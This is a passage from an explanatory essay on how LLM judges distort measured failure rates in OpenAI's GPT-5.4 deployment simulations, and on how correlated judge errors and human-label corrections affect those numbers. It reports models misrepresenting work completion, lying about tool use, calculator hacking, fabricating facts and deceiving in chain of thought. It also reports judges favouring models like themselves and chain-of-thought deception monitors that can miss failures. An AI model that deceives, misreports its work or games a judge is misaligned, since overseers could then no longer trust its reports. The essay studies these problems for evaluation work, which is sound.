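|---|---|---|
| First forecasts | 11 of 20, *p* = 0.64 | 7 of 9, *p* = 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts | 12 of 20, *p* = 0.20 | 8 of 9, *p* = 0.006 |
| Revised forecasts, mistakes corrected | 11 of 20, *p* = 0.66 | 6 of 9, *p* = 0.047 |

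Both mistakes had made the simulation look better than it was, and the researchers deserve credit for reporting them. They also warn against treating the final result against challenging prompts as confirmatory, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. A July revision of the paper by Williams and colleagues left these figures unchanged.

### An error breakdown with no term for the judge

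To find out why forecasts for GPT-5.4 were wrong, Williams and colleagues divided the error into two parts. One part comes from the conversations, because people may have used GPT-5.4 differently from GPT-5.2. To measure it, the researchers had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in conversations from both periods and compared the rates. The other part comes from the environment, meaning the software and tools with which the model produces its replies. To measure this, they compared GPT-5.4's rewritten replies in its own conversations with the replies it had actually given. As a formula,

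forecast / measured rate = (rewritten, old conversations / rewritten, new conversations) × (rewritten, new conversations / measured rate).

The environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was generating the simulated replies with different software from the live product. They have since corrected this.

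Every rate in this formula is a judged rate, and there is no term for the judge. One way to add it is to let *m* be the number of flags per actual failure. Then

forecast / measured rate = (true simulated rate / true real rate) × (*m* on the simulated side / *m* on the real side).

OpenAI's breakdown splits the left-hand side into conversations and environment. It describes errors in the true rates only if *m* is the same throughout. *m* can differ even when the judge has the same recall and false-positive rate on both sides, because it also depends on how common the failure is. In the 40-versus-10 example, the judge with 50% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.05% raises 1.75 flags per actual failure on the real side and 5.5 on the simulated side. The second factor is therefore about 3.1, which reduces a fourfold error in the true rates to a factor of 1.3 in the judged rates, and a breakdown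 of judged rates could explain only that 1.3.

If the judge's error rates differ between real and simulated data, the difference will appear under one of the two existing headings. Suppose a repeated web search returns different pages, and the judge therefore wrongly concludes that a reply invented its source. The breakdown would count the extra flags as an environment error. That classification is reasonable, since better software might fix the problem, but the extra flags would wrongly suggest that the model had behaved differently in the simulation.

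The researchers note that the two parts of the error can be in opposite directions and partly cancel. Judge error could also partly cancel either of them. The total error can therefore be small even when several of the errors that make it up are large.

Williams and colleagues attribute the large miss on calculator hacking mainly to the environment, which is plausible because the failure involves misusing a tool. But the rates would look the same if the judge had been worse at recognising calculator hacking in rewritten replies. At 35.2 per 100,000, a sample of 700,000 real replies would contain about 250 flagged ones, few enough for people to read. The simulated replies would be harder to check, because people would have to search the unflagged ones for cases the judge had missed.

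### OpenAI's case for its judge

The researchers define each rate as the output of a fixed procedure that "may be imperfect", and ask how well the simulation predicts that output. They don't claim to have measured true rates. Under their definition, the judge's errors don't invalidate any of the results. For example, if the simulation predicts that flags for lying about tools will triple and they do, the forecast was right.

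This is enough for OpenAI's main use of the forecasts. The GPT-5.4 system card describes them primarily as a check for regressions, meaning failures that have become more common since the previous model. Constant errors matter little for that purpose. A large predicted rise would lead the company to investigate further.

But OpenAI also gives absolute figures in the card, which the judge's errors affect in full. It estimates that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's outputs would comply with its harassment policy, or 46.6 violations per 100,000. OpenAI predicted that the rate in actual use would be lower because the product has other safeguards besides the model, but the judge later measured 63.4. Without the judge's recall and false-positive rate for harassment, we don't know whether the true figure is closer to 20 or 200.

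The large misses support OpenAI's case because they show that a shared judge can reveal differences between simulated and real replies. If sharing a judge guaranteed agreement, the forecast for calculator hacking would not have been 21 times too low. However, each miss is evidence about only one kind of failure. The miss on calculator hacking shows that false alarms are rare for that failure, but not that they are rare for misrepresenting work completion.

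OpenAI also says that it reused judges it had already validated, citing its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The card reports a test of a monitor that reads the chain of thought and flags deception. The monitor did well for such a difficult task, with an estimated recall of 84% and a precision (the share of its flags that were correct) of 81% on an internal dataset of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations.

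However, these figures combine many kinds of deception, and precision, like kappa, depends on how common deception is in the dataset. The monitor flagged about 2.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's replies in conversations representative of actual use. If 19% of those flags were wrong, that would be about 400 false alarms per 100,000 replies. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI's judge reported fewer than 400 flags per 100,000 for each of the 20 failures, and only 8.3 for falsely claiming to be working in the background. The judge's false-positive rate for each failure must therefore be below 400 per 100,000, but the exact rates can't be determined from the test of the general monitor.

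The card also describes a judge that uses web search to find factual errors. It agreed with people on 75% of claims, and when OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the judge tended to catch more real errors than the people did. But finding factual errors is a different task from detecting what Williams and colleagues call fabricated facts, which are statements the model presents as true while its chain of thought indicates otherwise. For disallowed content, the card's main section describes LLM judges but gives no recall or false-positive rate.

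Some of the validation may also be out of date. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced the evaluations for emotional reliance and mental health, so the original card can't have covered them. By the time of the GPT-5.4 study, OpenAI had changed its judges for the challenging prompts enough that it had to recompute GPT-5's scores.

### A test with public conversations

If a shared judge were the main cause of the agreement, forecasts based on less suitable conversations should do nearly as well. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) provide evidence on this in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, though their aim was to find out whether outsiders, who can't see OpenAI's private data, could also use deployment simulation.

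Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for allowing publication. The researchers had five OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, rewrite the last reply in each conversation. GPT-5 Thinking labelled the results for 19 kinds of failure, and the researchers compared the failure rates with those from actual use.

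The correlation was 0.65 on a log scale, and 95% of forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the measured rate. The forecasts were fairly rough, but the conversations were two to three years old, and the researchers had seen little reason to expect the method to work.

The main study used the same judge and found a correlation of 0.91. Sharing a judge was therefore not enough to produce a correlation that high. The two correlations aren't strictly comparable, because the sets of models and failures differ somewhat, and the judge may raise false alarms at a different rate on old conversations. Williams and colleagues made a more direct comparison for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Forecasts based on recent conversations were off by an average factor of 1.75, compared with 2.44 for those based on WildChat.

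Forecasts based on WildChat were worst for six failures closely connected with tools and longer tasks, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting work completion. The errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the others. WildChat has few conversations involving tools or longer tasks, so we would expect this pattern if the forecasts depend on the conversations and not just on the judge.

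Calculator hacking is an exception. GPT-5.1 did it about as often in WildChat conversations as in actual use, although the failure was unknown when people wrote those messages. The old conversations can't have contained examples for the model to copy, so the simulation must have brought out GPT-5.1's own tendency.

Sheahan and Carroll also tested whether fixed quirks of the dataset or the judge could explain their results. For each failure, they ranked the models by how often it occurred in the WildChat simulation, then by how often it occurred in actual use. A judge that flags harassment too often would raise every model's rate without changing the ranking. The average rank correlation across 18 failures was 0.57, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. A permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the data to see how often chance alone would produce such a result, gave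 *p* = 0.00002.

This is a good argument, for the same reason as the test of direction. It rules out the kind of false alarms that produced the correlation of 0.98 in the furniture shop, but not judging errors that depend on which model is being judged. GPT-5 Thinking was both the judge and one of the five models in the rankings. If it was too lenient towards its own replies, it would rank too well in both the simulation and actual use. With only five models, one misplaced model can noticeably affect the correlation.

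Williams and colleagues report that, given two GPT-5-series models and one kind of failure, the WildChat simulation correctly predicted which model would do better 63.9% of the time. This is significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing, but a developer would not want to base a release decision on it.

### The match with Petri

Sheahan and Carroll compared replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts by 15 models from four AI companies. GPT-5.4 Thinking judged whether each reply contained any behaviour it considered misaligned, without a fixed list of failures.

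Sheahan and Carroll compared the resulting ranking with scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented multi-turn conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour, such as deception or undermining human oversight. Eleven models appeared in both sets of results, though the researchers had to infer some of the models' names from release dates in a published chart. The rank correlation was 0.97, and 53 of the 55 pairs of models were in the same order.

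A single judge's quirks can't explain why the rankings agree. The chart with the Petri scores dates from January 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. The conversations were also very different. About two thirds of those from WildChat had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. By Campbell and Fiske's standard, this agreement is better evidence of validity than any match between rates from one judge. But the methods overlap, since Petri also uses a language model to score the conversations.

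Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the match and say they don't know which is correct. The first is that everyday conversations contain a broad safety signal that also predicts how a model will behave when the stakes are high. If so, a cheap test on public conversations could reveal a lot about rare and dangerous behaviour.

The second explanation, which they call more cautious, is that Petri's overall score depends largely on ordinary failures. A model can lose points in a dramatic scenario because it makes things up, follows instructions badly or agrees too readily. Both methods would then be measuring general quality, and the match would provide little evidence about high-stakes behaviour.

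The trend over time makes the second explanation easier to believe. Both sets of scores show similar trends across successive models. If newer models are better in most respects, two tests of quite different things can produce nearly the same ranking. The agreement would be more informative if it held among models released at about the same time, or for Petri's most serious scenarios alone.

Sheahan and Carroll also worried that their judge might favour other OpenAI models, but an o3-based judge produced almost the same ranking.

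## Whether different judges make different mistakes

The furniture shop could check its judge by having another one relabel the same conversations, but this can reveal only the errors the two don't share. The shop could run the same model again, use another model from the same developer, use one from a different developer, or assemble a panel. Each successive option should reduce the overlap between the judges' errors, though often by less than one might expect.

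### Asking the same judge again

A language model's output is partly random, so a judge may pass a conversation on one run and fail it on the next. Taking the majority label over several runs removes most of this noise, but the noise largely averages out across 10,000 conversations anyway. Repeated runs also don't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked models trivia and science questions and drew 15 more answers to each question that a model got wrong. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. Larger models in the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 series made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. A standard detection method, which treats varying answers as a warning sign, had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors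 but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones (guessing would give 0.5). The low scores are partly due to the study's design, because the method relies on variation and the researchers had selected errors without any.

A model's agreement with itself is some evidence that its answer is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers to hard science and maths questions, drawn in batches of 50. The majority answer was more likely to be right in batches with more agreement, but the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59. Agreement was least useful for the most consistent frontier model, which was overconfident without being more accurate.

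Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, suggest that consistency may even be a bad sign. They had ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, produce something to a specification, such as a valid example of a concept, and then judge whether it met the specification. They also measured how often each model repeated mistakes from a catalogue of physician-confirmed medical errors. The more consistent models, those that more often judged their own output to meet the specification, also repeated more of the mistakes, even after adjusting for medical exam scores. A rise of 0.1 in consistency, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was associated with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

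With only ten models, this is thin evidence (*p* = 0.036 on the stricter of two calculations). A general tendency to say yes may also explain some of the measured consistency. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes on that concept. The study gives no reason to think that making a judge more consistent would make it worse, but consistency is not a good reason to choose one.

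### A second judge from the same developer

Sheahan and Carroll ranked 15 models by how often their replies to WildChat prompts were misaligned, then replaced the original judge with o3, an older OpenAI model. The two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.971. Models moved by about half a place on average, and only 5 of the 105 pairs of models changed order.

The ranking therefore doesn't depend on a quirk of one judge. But o3 is also an OpenAI model, so both judges could favour their own company's models. If each moved every OpenAI model up three places, their rankings would still match perfectly. The judges could also produce matching rankings while flagging replies at different rates. The repeat covered only the WildChat ranking, so we don't know whether o3 would have found the same agreement between OpenAI's forecasts and the rates in actual use.

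### Judges from other developers

The usual advice is to use a judge from a different company. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption behind this advice, that different models make different mistakes, on more than 350 models. They used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. They also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs.

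Two good models will often agree simply because both are right. To exclude this, Kim and colleagues took only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. On HELM, they did so 60% of the time on average, where random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. (The 60% is easy to misread. It is not the share of one model's errors that the other model also makes.)

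Other things being equal, models from the same company agreed more on their errors, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM. On Hugging Face, a shared architecture added 7.6 points. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13 points more than two average models. A developer who picks the best model from each of two companies may therefore get more shared errors than one who picks two mediocre models from the same company.

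Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the HELM questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

Some of this agreement may be harmless. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a question can have one especially tempting wrong answer, which better models are more likely to choose. And if the answer key is wrong, good models that give the right answer will count as sharing an error.

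The researchers then used the best model from each company as a judge, which marked other models' answers by comparing them with its own. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it rejected right answers it didn't know. A judge's errors can therefore also change with the model being judged.

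### Overlap beyond what accuracy predicts

For two pass-or-fail judges, the important measure is how often both are wrong about the same conversation. The measure that Kim and colleagues used doesn't work here because a pass-or-fail label can be wrong in only one way, so two judges that are both wrong always agree.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called error consistency. Let *c*ₒ be the observed share of items on which two judges are both right or both wrong. If their accuracies are *a*₁ and *a*₂ and their errors are independent, the expected share is

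*c*ₑ = *a*₁·*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)·(1 − *a*₂),

and error consistency is (*c*ₒ − *c*ₑ) / (1 − *c*ₑ). It has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but compares whether the judges are right instead of which label they choose. Two judges that are each right 90% of the time would match on 82% of items by chance. If they match on 91%, their error consistency is 0.5, and they are both wrong on 5.5% of items, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

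Goel and colleagues extended error consistency to use the probabilities that models assign to each answer, and to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement. With plain yes-or-no labels, their version reduces to the original measure.

For rare failures, a developer should calculate the overlap separately for conversations with and without the failure. Suppose two judges each have 60% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, like the furniture shop's, and their errors are independent within each group. Their error consistency over all conversations would still be 0.11, because both are wrong much more often on the failures.

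Goel and colleagues then tested whether judges favour models that make mistakes similar to their own. Nine open models judged free-text answers to 8,707 hard questions without seeing the correct answers. The evaluated models also answered the same questions as multiple choice, which provided an independent measure of accuracy and similarity. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, and the correlations between similarity and score were still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate on multiple choice.

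Self-preference therefore looks like an extreme case of a broader tendency, and using a judge from another company only partly avoids the problem. Among 130 models, mistakes also became more alike as accuracy rose, even between models from different developers. The models are from 2024 or earlier, and the study can't show that similarity causes the favourable scores.

### Why overlap matters more for rare failures

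Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, split shared error into two parts. If two judges have error rates *e*₁ and *e*₂ and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, then

share that both get wrong = *e*₁·*e*₂ + *ρ*·√(*e*₁·(1 − *e*₁)·*e*₂·(1 − *e*₂)).

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the excess. The researchers had 15 open models from five families assess true and false claims, and used simple classifiers to read the verdicts from the models' internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. They conclude that developers should measure accuracy and overlap instead of relying on model family.

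Error rates in that study were around 20%, so chance alone accounted for about half of the shared errors. When error rates are tiny, chance accounts for almost none of the shared errors, and the correlation between the judges' errors matters far more. In the 40-versus-10 example, suppose that two judges each have 50% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.05%, and that the developer counts only conversations that both flag. The table gives the expected counts per 100,000 conversations.

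| What the developer counts | Error correlation | Real side | Simulated side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge's flags | – | 70 | 55 | 1.3 |
| Flags from both judges | 0 | 10 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Flags from both judges | 0.1 | 16 | 8 | 2.1 |
| Flags from both judges | 0.3 | 28 | 18 | 1.5 |

If the judges' errors are independent, requiring both judges to flag a failure removes nearly all false alarms and recovers the true ratio of four, though it also discards three quarters of the failures. If the errors have a correlation of even 0.1, the measured ratio is only about half the true one. At 0.3, adding the second judge hardly helps.

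A second judge helps only if the developer compares the two judges' verdicts on individual conversations. Comparing their totals would not help, even if their errors were independent. Each judge's totals would still be about 70 and 55, because each has its own false alarms, and the developer might take the agreement as confirmation that the simulation is nearly right.

### How many judges a panel is worth

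The same reasoning extends to larger panels. Suppose *n* judges have equal error rates, and the errors of every pair have a correlation of *ρ*. Count each judge's error on an item as 1 or 0, with variance *σ*². If the errors were independent, their average would have a variance of *σ*²/*n*. Correlation adds a covariance of *ρσ*² for each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs, so

variance of the average = [*nσ*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*ρσ*²] / *n*² = *σ*²·[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*] / *n*.

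A panel of *m* independent judges would have a variance of *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

Nine judges are equivalent to two independent judges when *ρ* is about 0.44. As the panel grows, *m* approaches 1/*ρ*, so at that correlation even a thousand judges would be equivalent to only about 2.3 independent ones.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula from survey statistics to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Correlations differ between pairs of judges, so Kohli used the average over the 36 pairs, which gave 2.18 effective votes. A second method that doesn't assume equal correlations gave 2.16.

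In two of the three datasets, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, they chose the more plausible of two explanations. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their most common answer counted as correct. With 1,000 items from each dataset, the panel was worth 2.18, 2.35 and 2.48 votes. On RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two answers, the average correlation was 0.44 and the panel was worth 1.99 votes.

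On the first dataset, all nine judges were wrong on the same 51 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. On the other two datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, although a developer would need correct labels to know which judge was best. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated.

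Using judges from different model families made little difference here too. Pairs from the same family had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for other pairs. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Some of these shared errors are debatable. On 22 of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, fewer than half of the people had chosen the "correct" label. But ambiguity doesn't explain the whole result, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

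The effective number can also overstate how good a panel is, because it describes an average over all items. Nine judges are no better than one at catching a failure that none of them can detect. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examined how often 67 models all fail on the same question. On open-ended maths, coding and science questions, pairwise correlations understated this rate by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3. On almost every multiple-choice question, at least one model got the answer right.

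### An earlier experiment with independent programs

Software engineers had the same hope decades ago. They expected that teams working separately from the same specification would make different mistakes, so a majority vote among their programs would be extremely reliable. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple missile-defence problem, and the researchers ran each version on a million random inputs.

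The programs were individually very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. There were far more shared failures than independent errors could explain. The programmers had worked separately, but many of them found the same parts of the problem hard.

LLM judges are even less likely to make independent mistakes, because their developers train them on much of the same text. But Les Hatton later calculated from the experiment's results that a majority vote of three versions would still be much more reliable than a typical single version.

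### Errors that come from a shared rubric

Judges from different companies usually still receive the same rubric and conversation excerpts. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (Gun, 2026) shows how much sharing inputs can matter. Four open models from Google, Alibaba and Nvidia searched passages from 15,600 annual reports by US companies for numerical debt covenants, such as a borrower's promise not to exceed a certain ratio of debt to earnings.

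Gun then changed one rule that all four models shared, so that covenants they had found in loan agreements attached to the reports also counted. This raised the share of reports that each model flagged by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points, but changed the disagreement between any two models by at most 0.3 points. An error that appears in every model's output cancels out when the outputs are compared.

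The rule also changed a comparison between two sets of texts. Covenants appeared to become about 13 points more common between the early 2000s and the early 2020s when the attachments were left out, but under 8 points more common when they were included. A rule shared by every judge could distort a comparison between real and simulated conversations in the same way. The judges would agree with one another about equally well whether or not the rule was right.

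To see what the models had missed together, Gun had Anthropic and OpenAI models read a sample of the reports in full. Of 220 reports in which all four models had found nothing, 16 contained a covenant. Each of these misses came from a shared rule, such as how the software selected passages or which kinds of clause were requested in the prompt. None occurred because all four models overlooked a clause they had been told to look for. As with the ordering bot, such misses are easier to fix than failures of recognition. But language models also did the full readings, so the count would leave out any covenants they missed too.

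Other studies find the same pattern without identifying the cause as clearly. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models labelled the reasons for students' mistakes in 100 excerpts from maths tutoring. The models agreed with one another (kappas of 0.76 to 0.78) more than they agreed with the human labels (0.52 to 0.60). *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with a cheaper kind of automated judge and found that their errors were also correlated. Possible reasons include conventions missing from the rubric, similar training and disagreement among the human raters, but the data were not enough to tell them apart.

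### What a second judge can still add

Partial independence is still useful. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions to which Qwen2.5-14B always gave the same wrong answer. Adding internal signals from that Llama model also raised the AUROC for detecting another Qwen model's self-consistent errors from 0.83 to 0.88. However, these were free-text answers, which can be wrong in many ways. Two judges that choose only between "pass" and "fail" are more likely to make the same mistake.

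Disagreement between judges can also help people choose which items to check. In Kohli's first dataset, the panel was right on 91% of the items on which all nine judges agreed and on 63% of the rest. Suppose the furniture shop adds a second judge with the same 60% recall and 1% false-positive rate. If the two judges' errors were independent, exactly one judge would flag 48 of the 100 failures in the shop's 10,000 real conversations, and neither would flag 16. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, exactly one judge would flag 24 failures and neither would flag 28. The shop would then have only 122 disputed conversations to read, and about a fifth of them would contain a failure. The first judge would have missed half of those failures. But reading the disputed conversations would not uncover the 28 failures that neither judge flagged.

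Gorbett and colleagues propose a way to find some of these hidden errors without human labels. They ask both judges about a claim and its opposite, exactly one of which must be true. If both judges accept both claims, they share an error. On three datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this check could prove an error rate of 2% to 11%. It misses cases where both judges consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

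We can also allow for shared bias when deciding how much to trust agreement between judges. Suppose a label has a 70% chance of being correct, and each reviewing judge confirms a correct label 90% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. If the judges' errors are independent, three confirmations raise the probability that the label is correct to 99.5%. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the judges share a bias that makes them confirm a wrong label 90% of the time too. Three confirmations then raise the probability only to 88%, and more confirmations could never raise it above 89%.

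Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, built a quality-control method on this idea. It jointly tracks the probability that a label is correct and the probability of a shared bias, then decides whether to accept the label, request another review, obtain a fresh label, refer the case to an arbiter or leave it unresolved. In tests where shared bias made repeated reviews unreliable, this reduced the expected cost of errors and checking by a modest 4.65% on average, compared with tracking the two probabilities separately. The method assumes that the developer knows how common the bias is and how strongly it affects the judges.

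Most of the evidence on correlated errors also comes from models answering questions, and judging may be different. Mancoridis and Hitzig found that benchmark scores could not explain how consistently models judged their own work, so being good at answering doesn't guarantee being good at checking. Two judges' errors could therefore be more or less correlated on support conversations than on exam questions. The furniture shop would have to measure the correlation on its own conversations, using human labels to establish when each judge is wrong.

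## Correcting the comparison with human labels

A developer can also use human labels to correct the judged rates themselves. People label a random sample of the conversations the judge has labelled, and the developer uses that sample to estimate the judge's errors and adjust the judged rate for the whole set. People read only part of the data, although that part can still be very large when failures are rare.

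### Working backwards from the error rates

The judged rate equals *f* + (*r* − *f*)·*p*, where *r* is the judge's recall, *f* its false-positive rate and *p* the true rate. If the developer knows *r* and *f*, the only unknown is *p*. Subtracting *f* from both sides and dividing by *r* − *f* gives

estimated true rate = (judged rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this estimator in 1978 for medical screening tests. For the furniture shop's real conversations, it gives (1.59% − 1%) / (60% − 1%) = 1%, which is the true rate.

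In practice the shop has to estimate *r* and *f*. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would contain about ten failures, and the judge would wrongly flag about ten of the other 990. The standard error of the estimate of *f* would then be about 0.3 percentage points. If the estimate were 0.7%, the corrected rate would be 1.5%. If it were 1.3%, the corrected rate would be 0.5%, and if it were 1.6%, the corrected rate would be slightly below zero.

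Errors in recall affect the corrected rate less. If the shop estimated recall at 50% instead of 60%, the corrected rate would be 1.2%. In general, an error in *f* shifts the estimate (1 − *p*)/*p* times as much as an equal error in *r*, a ratio that Shen and colleagues also derive for their own method. This ratio is 99 at a true rate of 1% and about 2,500 at 40 per 100,000.

The interval around the corrected rate therefore has to include the uncertainty in *r* and *f*. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark of authoritarian tendencies in language models, does this by repeatedly resampling the human-annotated data, each time recalculating both error rates and reapplying the formula.

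Checking that the judge's overall rate matches the human rate is not enough, because misses and false alarms can offset each other. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), an open model called Zephyr labelled 43.0% of a set of tweets as hateful, which was the correct share, but it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others.

The estimator fails when the judge flags nothing. In one batch of 100 conversations with the ordering bot, the automated check flagged none and people confirmed 23 defects. The formula then gives −*f*/(*r* − *f*), which is zero or negative regardless of the true rate. If *r* and *f* are both zero, the result is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

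Zhang and colleagues conclude that a judged rate of zero can't bound the true rate without human data. This is right when the judge's recall could be zero, as it could here. But if the developer knew from other evidence that recall was 20%, no flags in 100 conversations would make a true rate above 15% unlikely.

### Adding the average gap

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't require separate estimates of *r* and *f*. It counts a failure as 1 and anything else as 0, and calculates

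estimated true rate = judge's average over all items + average of (human label − judge label) over the labelled items.

Suppose people label 1,000 of the shop's real conversations and find ten failures. The judge flagged six of those ten, plus ten conversations without a failure. On this sample the human rate is 1.0% and the judged rate is 1.6%, so the average gap is −0.6 points. Adding this gap to the judged rate for all 10,000 conversations gives a corrected rate of 1.59% − 0.6% = 0.99%.

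The correction works for any kind of judge error, including a blind spot, as long as people label a random sample large enough to contain the errors. It also works when the judge flags nothing. The judge's average is then zero, and the estimate is the rate at which people flagged items in the sample.

The correction can add more noise than it removes. People and the judge disagree on 14 of the 1,000 conversations, which is more than the number of failures, so the average gap between their labels is harder to estimate precisely than the human rate. The corrected rate would have a standard error of about 0.39 points, compared with 0.31 if the shop ignored the judge and used only the 1,000 human labels.

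A refinement called PPI++ deals with this by giving the judge's labels a weight between 0 and 1, which it estimates from the data. In large samples the result is never less precise than the human labels alone. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for the benefit. If *ρ* is the correlation between human and judge labels, then *n* human labels among *N* items are worth

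*n* / (1 − *ρ*²·(1 − *n*/*N*))

human labels without a judge.

For the shop's judge, *ρ*² is 0.22, so 1,000 human labels combined with the judge's scores give about as much precision as 1,250 human labels alone. The judge helps less when failures are rarer. In the 40-versus-10 example, a judge with 50% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.05% would increase the effective number of human labels by at most 17% for the real data and 5% for the simulated data. The correction would then depend almost entirely on the human labels.

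Experiments have produced similarly small gains. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared LLM judges with workers' ratings of AI responses. Adding the judges' predictions to a small sample of worker ratings removed nearly all the bias. However, the estimates were typically no more precise than those from the worker ratings alone, and the intervals were wider at every sample size. *The RAT* (2026) added up to 5,000 labels from GPT-4o-mini to 200 human-labelled items. Thousands of the judge's labels could not replace a modest number of human ones because the judge had a high false-positive rate.

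### Limiting the judge's plausible error rates

Shen and colleagues try to improve estimates from a small human-labelled sample by ruling out implausible error rates. Their method, constrained maximum likelihood, finds the combination of true rate, recall and false-positive rate that best fits both that sample and the judge's labels on everything else. The error rates must fall within ranges calculated from the human-labelled sample.

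By default, the method uses 75% credible intervals for the judge's recall and false-positive rate. If the judge caught six of ten failures and wrongly flagged ten of 990 other conversations, the intervals would be about 42% to 74% for recall and about 0.7% to 1.5% for the false-positive rate. The intervals narrow with more labels.

The researchers tested the method on toxic comments and on unsafe replies by a small chatbot. Its mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of PPI++ and similar methods, and the difference was largest when human labels were scarce. A version that splits the items by the judge's confidence and lets the error rates differ between the groups reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative.

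Restricting the error rates to allowed ranges introduces some bias. The bias was negligible in these tests, but if the ranges exclude the true error rates, more data won't remove it. A wrong range for the false-positive rate is especially harmful when failures are rare, for the reason given above.

Arawjo's open-source package, evalstats, applies PPI++ to nine common statistical tests, so that a researcher comparing two systems can correct the comparison for judge bias. He checked it in about 3.7 million simulated trials in which there was no real difference. The corrected tests produced false positives at about the intended rate, even with several judge biases at once. Tests on uncorrected judge scores often found differences that didn't exist.

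For scores on a five-point scale, that risk was highest when the judge's agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call almost perfect. This is probably because such a judge's scores have little random noise, so even a small consistent bias looks statistically significant. With yes-or-no labels, higher agreement reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

Both methods assume that people label a random sample, and evalstats became less reliable in simulations that broke this assumption. Shen and colleagues also assume that the judge's error rates lie in the ranges they calculate, while evalstats assumes nothing about the judge. They point out that maximum likelihood without those ranges is exactly as precise as PPI++ in large samples. The number of human labels therefore usually matters more than the choice of method.

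Neither method was designed for very rare failures. Evalstats doesn't report a result with fewer than 15 human labels, which is a sensible minimum for five-point scores. But a random sample of 15 of the furniture shop's conversations would contain no failures 86% of the time. Arawjo also advises against using a judge if *ρ*² is below 0.2 and considers one worthwhile from 0.4. The shop's judge is barely above 0.2, and the judge in the 40-versus-10 example is below it.

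### Why each side needs its own labels

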